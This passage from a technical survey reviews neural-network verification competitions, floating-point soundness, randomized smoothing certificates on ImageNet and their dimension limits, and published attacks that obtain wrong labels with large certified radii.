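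There are fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, but each radius has its own separately trained network. Training on a larger ball penalises wide intervals more heavily, so the network trained at 8/255 probably has fewer undecided neurons, even though a larger ball leaves more neurons undecided in any given network. If so, the larger radius mainly lowers the network's accuracy and has less effect on verification time.

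The competition benchmark "Challenging Certified Training" consists of 60 of these queries. Kaulen drew ten from each network, based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken to solve them: two that took under 10 seconds, two between 10 and 100 seconds, three between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. The competition's time limit averaged six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11.

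SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Kaulen also entered, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, but never splits a case. On the same benchmark it found 11 counterexamples, as many as the winner, but no proofs. For these networks, then, nearly all the difficulty is in proving that no counterexample exists. Troxell and colleagues observe the same about verification benchmarks in general.

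### The 2026 competition

All tools in the competition ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost. On each instance (a single verification problem), a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it lost 150 points for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

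The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won with a score of 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 and solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with a score of 2,278.6 and solved 3,108 instances. PyRAT came third with a score of 1,813.6.

The 94% is the share of instances solved on a chosen set of benchmarks, not a success rate on ordinary networks. The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples for the other 1,182 solved instances, which were more than a third of the total solved. Nearly a third of all instances come from a single benchmark on sentence classification, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters. The people who proposed benchmarks also selected the instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team made the task harder by removing images that a simple linear relaxation could already verify.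 However, many of the networks were easier to verify because they had been trained to be robust or verifiable.

The results for α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show how weakly difficulty depends on a network's size.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
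| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG-16, a full-sized ImageNet classifier. But those properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and many leave most of the image unchanged. If only a few values can change, and only slightly, then few neurons can switch between active and inactive, even in a large network.

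The vision transformers were much harder to verify than VGG-16, although they are about 2,000 times smaller. A transformer's attention layers multiply computed values by each other and apply functions more complicated than the ReLU, which are harder to enclose between straight lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had cut the networks down to two or three layers. The radius was only 1/255, one grey level, but 77 of 200 instances remained unsolved after 100 seconds each. The team had removed the easiest images, so the share of instances solved would be higher for all images, but these networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

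No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances on the traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, so most were not robust. Almost all the weights in these networks are restricted to +1 and −1, and two of the three networks are more than 95% accurate on German road signs.

### What better engineering changes

Better engineering has made verification much faster on some problems. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the instances took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware, and the rest comes from tighter bounds, better choices of what to split, and graphics processors that compute the bounds for many cases at once.

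Building such a tool has also become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as possibly new. In the main track, Vibecheck solved 98% as many instances as α,β-CROWN, the product of years of research, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck. On the hardest certified networks, it solved 33 instances to the winner's 38. Bak has experience building verifiers and is one of the competition's organisers, so the result does not show that a newcomer could have done the same.

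When running time grows exponentially, a faster verifier can handle only slightly larger problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a claim by the α,β-CROWN team that a new method cut running time by more than half when verifying networks for stable control. If the number of cases doubles with every undecided neuron, a verifier that is twice as fast can handle one more neuron in the same time, and one that is a thousand times faster can handle about ten more. Larger gains have to come from discarding cases earlier, but NP-hardness implies that no way of doing so will be fast on every network unless 3-SAT can also be solved quickly.

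The worst case need not matter for networks that people actually use, and nobody has shown that practical image classifiers resemble encoded logic formulas. But difficulty does depend on details that have nothing to do with what a network computes. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons are undecided. A neuron whose input z is always positive simply outputs z, for example, and so does the combination

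t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

If t lies within the range of z, both new neurons are undecided. On 120 instances that included networks rewritten by ReluSplitter, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, while six of the other eight tools solved fewer than 80%. These results suggest that better engineering can overcome this particular obstacle, but two networks with identical behaviour can still differ greatly in how long a proof takes.

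### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even a complete verifier's proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) points out that this format cannot represent even 0.1 exactly. Results can also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different scores from the same network.

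The verifier also rounds its own bounds, and some tools guard against the resulting errors. PyRAT's developers, for instance, state that its results on ordinary processors are sound in floating-point arithmetic. Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when the true class's lead over the other classes is close to zero. A verifier usually stops as soon as its lower bound on that lead is above zero, so the lead it proves may be small enough for rounding errors to matter.

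Floating-point verification can also start from the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 test problems written in C, with properties that concern the actual floating-point code, and tries eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle if they assume exact arithmetic.

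The 2026 competition organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and also changed how they judged the outputs of counterexamples. They ran each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the standard software for executing networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another tool's proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not count against another tool.

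Under these rules, a false proof can be detected only if some tool finds a counterexample. This is a weakness on the vision transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody refuted any of these proofs, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples and warns that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

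Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that garbled the counterexamples it had found. SobolBox samples inputs and declares a property true if the sampled outputs look safe, without attempting a sound proof. The totals do not separate false proofs from false alarms, although a false proof is much worse for anyone relying on a certificate.

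Test problems with known answers can expose errors in verifiers. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains instances with counterexamples hidden so that ordinary attacks miss them, and a tool that reports a proof of robustness for such an instance must be wrong. The one incorrect result of α,β-CROWN came from this benchmark, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. Troxell and colleagues instead use networks that they have proved robust by hand, so any counterexample reported for these must be false. Their tests uncovered several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers.

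A more direct remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, another verifier. The constraints in each case of a branch-and-bound search are linear. By Farkas' lemma, if they cannot all hold, there are multipliers that add them up to an obvious contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the multipliers takes work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a program can do without rounding. The proof needs multipliers for every case where the search ended, so the amount of checking grows with the number of those cases. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition.

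## Randomized smoothing of ImageNet classifiers

Randomized smoothing needs no search through cases because it does not analyse the network's layers. Its guarantee applies to a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier, built on top of the trained network f, the base classifier. For a given input, g returns the class that f predicts most often when independent random noise is added to each input value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

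### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image x in four steps:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most common class, A.
2. Make n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many of them f assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability that f returns A under noise. The bound is too high with probability at most α.
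4. If p is above one half, return A with the certified L2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Step 2 uses fresh copies because the class that wins a small vote may have won by luck, and counting those votes again would make p too high.

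With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, if the classifier labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "panda", the lower confidence bound p on the probability of that label is about 0.897 and the certified L2 radius is about 0.32. If it labels 99,000 copies "panda", the radius is about 0.57.

A more general formula also uses an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability: R = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]. The simpler version sets q to 1 − p, its largest possible value.

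### Why the bound holds

If an attacker shifts x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it. The new distribution overlaps the old one, so the vote share of class A cannot change abruptly. The proof uses the worst case among all classifiers that give A a share p at x.

A shift along δ makes points further along that direction more likely and points further back less likely. How much more or less depends only on a point's position along δ. The classifier that loses the most votes is therefore the one that assigns A to everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and another class to everything beyond it. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x to enclose a share p of the cloud. After the shift, the share of A is

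Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same classifier shows that the bound is tight. It assigns exactly a share p of the noisy copies of x to A, and its smoothed prediction changes as soon as the shift exceeds R. Since f could be this classifier, no larger radius can be proved from p alone. A real network may well be more robust than this radius guarantees.

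The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can have any size or design. For example, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the procedure to models that take both images and text.

The proof requires p to be a share of all the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that discard some copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. If a system discards 90% of the copies and classifies 90% of the rest as "panda", p is 0.09. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the remaining votes give a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total and using the formula with the runner-up gives exactly 0.1. The paper also reports answers that changed inside the claimed radius for AuditVotes, a published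 system with such a filter.

### How many copies a radius takes

The number of copies limits the certified radius, even for a network that gives the same answer everywhere. If f returns A on all n copies, the best lower bound is p = α^(1/n), because with any smaller probability a unanimous vote would occur less than a fraction α of the time. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this gives p ≈ 0.99993 and a maximum radius of about 3.81σ.

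The next table gives the number of unanimous copies each radius requires at α = 0.001. The times assume the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet in 2019, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Certified radius | Unanimous copies needed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 40 | less than 0.1 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 4 minutes |
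| 5σ | about 24 million | 7.4 hours |

The number of trials needed rises steeply with the certified radius because the normal distribution has thin tails. Certifying a radius of 5σ requires showing that f errs on fewer than about three in ten million noisy copies of the image, which takes tens of millions of trials.

Certifying a small radius takes far fewer noisy copies of an image if the vote is clear. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, uses this to decide whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. His procedure updates its confidence bounds as votes come in and stops once they show whether the top class's probability is above the threshold for that radius, with the same guarantee as a fixed sample. It saves few copies when the true probability is close to the threshold.

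*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic alternative, makes two objections to smoothing. The first is that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. The second is that even a 0.1% chance (α) of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies of the image. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because cutting α from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of copies needed to certify a given radius when all the copies are classified the same way. With 100,000 copies, that cut lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

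Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less computation. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds and classified 65% of ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.25, though the procedure abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a change slightly smaller than R can bring the two leading classes close to a tie and make the system abstain most of the time.

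### Why more noise costs accuracy

R is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise would double the radius without extra copies if p stayed the same, but more noise also lowers p by making images harder to recognise. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. The typical L2 length of this noise over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image is 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 for which developers use it. Networks trained only on clean photographs do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise added. This training helps only while enough of the picture remains recognisable.

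They certified 500 ImageNet test images at each noise level with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

For radius 2.0, their table gives σ = 0.5, which must be an error, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists the same result with a standard accuracy of 44%, which is the figure for σ = 1.0.

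In 2019 no other certified defence could handle full-size ImageNet images. A certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3.0 is an achievement, since random guessing among the thousand classes would get 0.1% right. However, the classifier misclassifies more than half of unaltered images.

### Removing the noise first

Carlini and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another base classifier f. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with purpose-built denoisers and reached a certified accuracy of 33% at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to recover pictures from random noise, and did no training of their own.

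A diffusion model is trained to denoise images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a smaller a means a noisier image. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise, which takes the same form when multiplied by √a if σ² = (1 − a)/a. The method therefore chooses the noise setting that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy image by √a, and runs the model once to estimate the clean image.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy, best specially trained model by 2022 | Certified accuracy, diffusion denoising | Standard accuracy, diffusion denoising |
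|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to radius 2, but in their own comparison an earlier method does slightly better at radii 1.5 and 2.0. That method's standard accuracy is only 49.8%, though. Their denoised classifier also had the advantage of extra training data.

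Even with denoising, more noise lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5, from 71.1% at σ = 0.25 to 50.0% at σ = 1.0. Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak results at large radii to invented detail, since denoising can turn a heavily corrupted photograph into a clear picture of something else. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which lowers the maximum certifiable radius to 3.2σ. At σ = 1.0 and α = 0.001, a certificate of radius 3.0 then allows at most three of the 10,000 copies to be classified differently from the rest.

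Diffusion models normally generate pictures over hundreds of small steps, but here a single step works better than the full random process because each extra step adds fresh noise and more invented detail. A more advanced sampler without this randomness beat the single step on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% with one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% with a stronger one, but it required 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one.

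Even a single step takes a lot of computation. For ImageNet, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million must both run on every copy. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, with 32 images in a batch. At that speed, 10,000 copies take about eight minutes if the figure is for the whole batch, or more than four hours if it is for each copy. Even at the faster rate, the 24 million copies for a radius of 5σ would take 13 days per photograph.

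Recent work has mostly tried to improve this combination or make it cheaper:

- *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same diffusion model and classifier on ImageNet but guides the denoising over several steps. It gains only slightly over Carlini and colleagues. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy and lowered standard accuracy.
- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) retrains the classifier on the errors that the denoiser makes, which improves results on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues had already gained a few points there by training their classifier on denoised images.
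- *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network to denoise and classify in a single step. It claims the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clearest lead at larger radii, and a much lower cost per copy than diffusion-based methods.

A cheaper network shortens every run but leaves the number of runs unchanged.

### The dimension limit

All these certificates are for the L2 norm. For an image with d values, the corners of an L-infinity ball of radius r are at an L2 distance of r√d from its centre, so an L2 certificate of radius R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the guaranteed L-infinity radius is about 1/388 of the L2 radius.

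An L-infinity certificate of one grey level therefore requires an L2 radius of 1.52. Carlini and colleagues reach 38.1% certified accuracy at a slightly smaller radius, 1.5. The usual CIFAR-10 L-infinity radius of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 12.2 on ImageNet. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white. With σ = 1.0, the certificate would need about 3 × 10³⁴ copies, all with the same label.

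The conversion reduces the certified radius much less for small images. For CIFAR-10 the divisor is 55, so an L-infinity radius of 2/255 requires an L2 radius of only 0.435. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) report in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that this method gave what was then the best certified accuracy at that L-infinity radius.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. They were right about the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, for which uniform noise works better than Gaussian noise. For L-infinity, three groups proved in 2020, each under its own assumptions, that no noise removes the dependence on d.

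*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest proof. It assumes independent noise with the same symmetric, continuous distribution in every value, and uses a base classifier that compares the sum of all d values with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by dε. The random errors partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The shift therefore exceeds the noise once ε is around σ/√d. A certificate based only on vote shares must hold for every base classifier with those shares, including this one.

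Under the bound, if the two leading classes have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, other independent noise could give at most about three times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise is far worse than Gaussian noise because its L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the input dimension.

Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution but use the same one for every image. They require that, for every possible base classifier, a lead of more than Δ in the vote guarantees robustness at L-infinity radius ε. The average squared noise per value must then be at least

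ε²·d·(1 − Δ)/(800·Δ²).

This grows in proportion to d, as it does for Gaussian noise, so dividing the L2 radius by √d is close to the best possible method. But the constant is very loose. For an ImageNet image with ε = 8/255 and Δ = 0.5, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.61 on the typical noise per value, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs σ ≈ 18. The theorem therefore shows how the required noise grows with d, but doesn't determine how much an image of a particular size needs.

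Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove the most general version in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, which lets the noise distribution differ from one image to the next. Their result covers schemes that meet two conditions. A vote share clearly above one half must guarantee robustness at radius ε, and for any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must have noticeably different vote shares at the two inputs. Any such scheme that uses only p has an L-infinity radius of at most a constant times 1/√d. In the L2 norm, the limit does not depend on d.

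The second condition is fairly strict in the L-infinity norm, though Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single value, black in one and white in the other, are a distance of 1 apart, and no photo classifier needs to distinguish them. Photographs of different classes usually differ in many values and can remain distinguishable under heavier noise. Cohen and colleagues make a related point about resolution. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image tolerates about four times the σ. If σ can grow with √d in this way, the L-infinity radius need not shrink as resolution rises.

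The theorems alone do not prove that certified L-infinity radii on ImageNet must be tiny. The measured accuracies are stronger evidence, because they already drop sharply at σ = 1.0, less than a third of the noise needed to certify a radius of 8/255.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar limit on the L2 radius itself, citing a bound by Wu and colleagues that contains the factor 5/√d. The bound multiplies this factor by the length within which a given share of the noise falls. For Gaussian noise this length is about σ√d, so √d cancels and the bound is roughly 5σ in any dimension.

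### Using more than the vote share

Yang and colleagues' limit applies to certificates based on p alone, and they name collecting more information about the base classifier as a way to avoid it. Dvijotham and colleagues had already done this in 2019 with an algorithm that computes many more statistics of the classifier's outputs under noise. It gives larger radii but is about 100 times slower, so the 110 seconds needed per ImageNet image at the 2019 speed would become about three hours.

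Estimating the runner-up's share separately takes little extra computation and gives a somewhat larger radius, especially with many classes. It does not remove the limit, because there is no reason for the runner-up's share to fall as the dimension rises. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) makes this argument for noise that varies with the input. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a method that used all the classes jointly could do better.

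In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure the vote under a second noise distribution, which can increase the certified radius. Suppose A wins 80% of the votes at σ = 0.5. The flat boundary of the worst-case classifier would then lie 0.42 from x, and at σ = 0.25 that classifier would give A 95.4% of the votes. If A's measured share at σ = 0.25 is 99%, f cannot be that classifier, and the worst one that fits both measurements has a larger radius.

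Li and colleagues prove, under assumptions they call mild, that their method can certify an L2 radius proportional to √d. Dividing that radius by √d gives an L-infinity radius that would no longer shrink as the dimension grows. They claim only that the method "may be able to break" the limit, since a proof about growth does not guarantee a large radius for a particular network. A year later, the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) still found plenty of theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it.

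*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still writes the standard certificate as a function of p alone, which makes it valid for any classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives up some of that generality by passing the noise through a linear approximation of the network around the image and computing the vote shares from a formula. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at nearly ten times the speed. In standard smoothing, using ten times as many noisy copies would raise the maximum certified radius only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ.

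## Image changes that fall outside the certified ball

An attacker does not have to stay inside the ball that a certificate covers. A soft shadow over part of a photograph can change the image by a large L2 distance while people still see the same object. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used changes of this kind to make certified classifiers return a wrong label with a large certified radius.

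### The Shadow Attack

Standard attacks raise the network's loss while keeping the change δ inside a norm ball. The Shadow Attack drops the ball and uses penalties instead. For a given wrong class, it searches for the δ that maximises

−L(x + δ, wrong class) − λ₁·C(δ) − λ₂·TV(δ) − λ₃·D(δ).

The first term is high when the classifier is confident in the wrong class. The attacker chooses the weights λ of the three penalties:

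- C(δ) grows with the average change in each colour channel, which limits the overall shift in colour and brightness;
- TV(δ), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, which keeps the change smooth;
- D(δ) measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ, so a low value means that pixels get lighter or darker but keep their colour.

A smooth change can satisfy all three and still have a large L2 norm, because it affects so many pixels.

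A smoothed classifier gives an attacked image a large radius only if the wrong label wins the vote over noisy copies by a wide margin, so Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image and took 300 optimisation steps. On images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always produced a wrong label when it could change the three colour channels separately, and did so 98.5% of the time when it had to change them equally.

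| Data set | σ | Mean certified radius, unaltered images | Mean certified radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images get larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25, and only by a small margin. They tried just ten target classes per ImageNet photograph to save computation, so trying more might have produced larger radii.

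The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training for the L-infinity norm. Here the attack used the bounds from training as its loss. At radius 2/255, the larger CROWN-IBP networks gave 46.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images a correct label with a certificate, and 50.2% of attacked images a wrong label with a certificate. At 8/255 the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%. (These come from the paper's table of errors. Its text puts the share of attacked images with certificates at 2/255 at roughly 15%, which does not fit the table.)

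None of this contradicts the theorems. Suppose the original x has a certificate of radius R for the right class, and the altered image x′ has one of radius R′ for a wrong class. The two balls cannot overlap, because the classifier gives only one answer at each point, so

‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R + R′.

A false label with a large certified radius therefore requires a large change to the image. Ghiasi and colleagues call such certificates "spoofed" but acknowledge that the guarantee still holds. They conclude that certificates, "while mathematically rigorous, are not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy".

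This affects any system that uses the radius as a confidence score. A filter that accepted only CIFAR-10 images with an above-average radius would tend to accept attacked images more often than clean ones. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, it would reject more attacked images than clean ones, but the two groups' radii overlap considerably.

### Smaller changes with the same effect

The changes in the Shadow Attack are large, so a person might notice them. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller changes to ImageNet images. Their attack, GhostCert, divides a photograph into regions along the outlines of objects and changes only the five that matter most to the classifier's decision. It limits the L2 size of the change to between 2 and 10.

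In one example from Vo and colleagues, the original photograph has a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.28 to get a wrong label with radius 1.14, while GhostCert needed a change of size 4 to get one with radius 1.23. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph, these changes would be about 8.7 and 2.6 grey levels per value. GhostCert concentrates its change in part of the picture, so the affected values change by more than 2.6 levels. Each certificate used 1,000 noisy copies, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If σ was 0.5 here, all 1,000 copies received the same wrong label.

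Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. GhostCert also worked against DensePure, which places a diffusion model in front of the classifier. At σ = 0.25, its success rate against DensePure ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the strongest of the three defences they tested.

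When an attack can aim for any wrong class, the paper's definition counts it as successful if the image is "not certified" as its original class, so the headline success rates can include cases where the classifier abstains. Attacks aimed at a chosen class face a stricter test, which requires a certificate for that class, and their success rates fall quickly as noise increases. In a small test on 20 images with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, GhostCert obtained no such certificates with changes of size 2, and obtained them for 30% of images with changes of size 10.

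There is also little evidence that people cannot see the changes. Online workers judged GhostCert images more natural than Shadow Attack images in 58% to 74% of comparisons. That shows an improvement over the older attack, but it does not measure how often people would notice the changes.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help an attacker find small changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses them in two stages:

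1. Starting from the original image, move in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead. A certificate of radius r at the current point rules out any change of class within r, so take a step longer than r and skip that region. Repeat until the class changes.
2. The new image usually has a certificate too, now for the wrong class. Move back towards the original by slightly less than its radius. The label is guaranteed to stay wrong, so the change gets smaller at no risk. Repeat.

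According to the paper's abstract, this attack produces the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median size of that change by more than 10%. The 74% does not describe success rates, and projected gradient descent, the standard attack, succeeded more often than this attack in every setting with randomized smoothing.

| Data set and σ | Success rate, certificate-based / standard | Smallest change of all attacks tested | Median L2 size |
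|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90 / 91% | 73 / 19% | 2.02 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91 / 92% | 87 / 4% | 0.83 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96 / 99% | 92 / 3% | 1.26 / 1.46 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63 / 82% | 84 / 13% | 1.14 / 2.05 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52 / 91% | 63 / 35% | 1.43 / 3.42 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the difference on ImageNet may come from the certificate-based attack failing on harder images. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-10, where both attacks nearly always succeed, and the gain there is about 10% to 14%. The certificate-based attack also takes less time, at 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.5 compared with 51 seconds for projected gradient descent.

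All of these changes necessarily lie outside the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 they were typically 56% larger than the radius, so no proof could extend it by more than about 56% on such images.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret. For a smoothed classifier, the operator would also have to publish only the label, because anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can compute the radius from the smoothing formula. An attacker could still train a substitute network and attack that, though this would take more effort, and the attack keeps its advantage even when σ is only an estimate. The paper leaves tests of this defence to future work.

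Keeping certificates secret does not help against the Shadow Attack or GhostCert, since both assume an attacker who has the network and can compute certificates privately. It also removes the reassurance a certificate could give users. Cullen and colleagues accept this in their 2025 position paper and would restrict certificates to people with trusted access to the model. They argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator, but this signal is weak on ImageNet, where many unaltered photographs have no certificate at useful radii.

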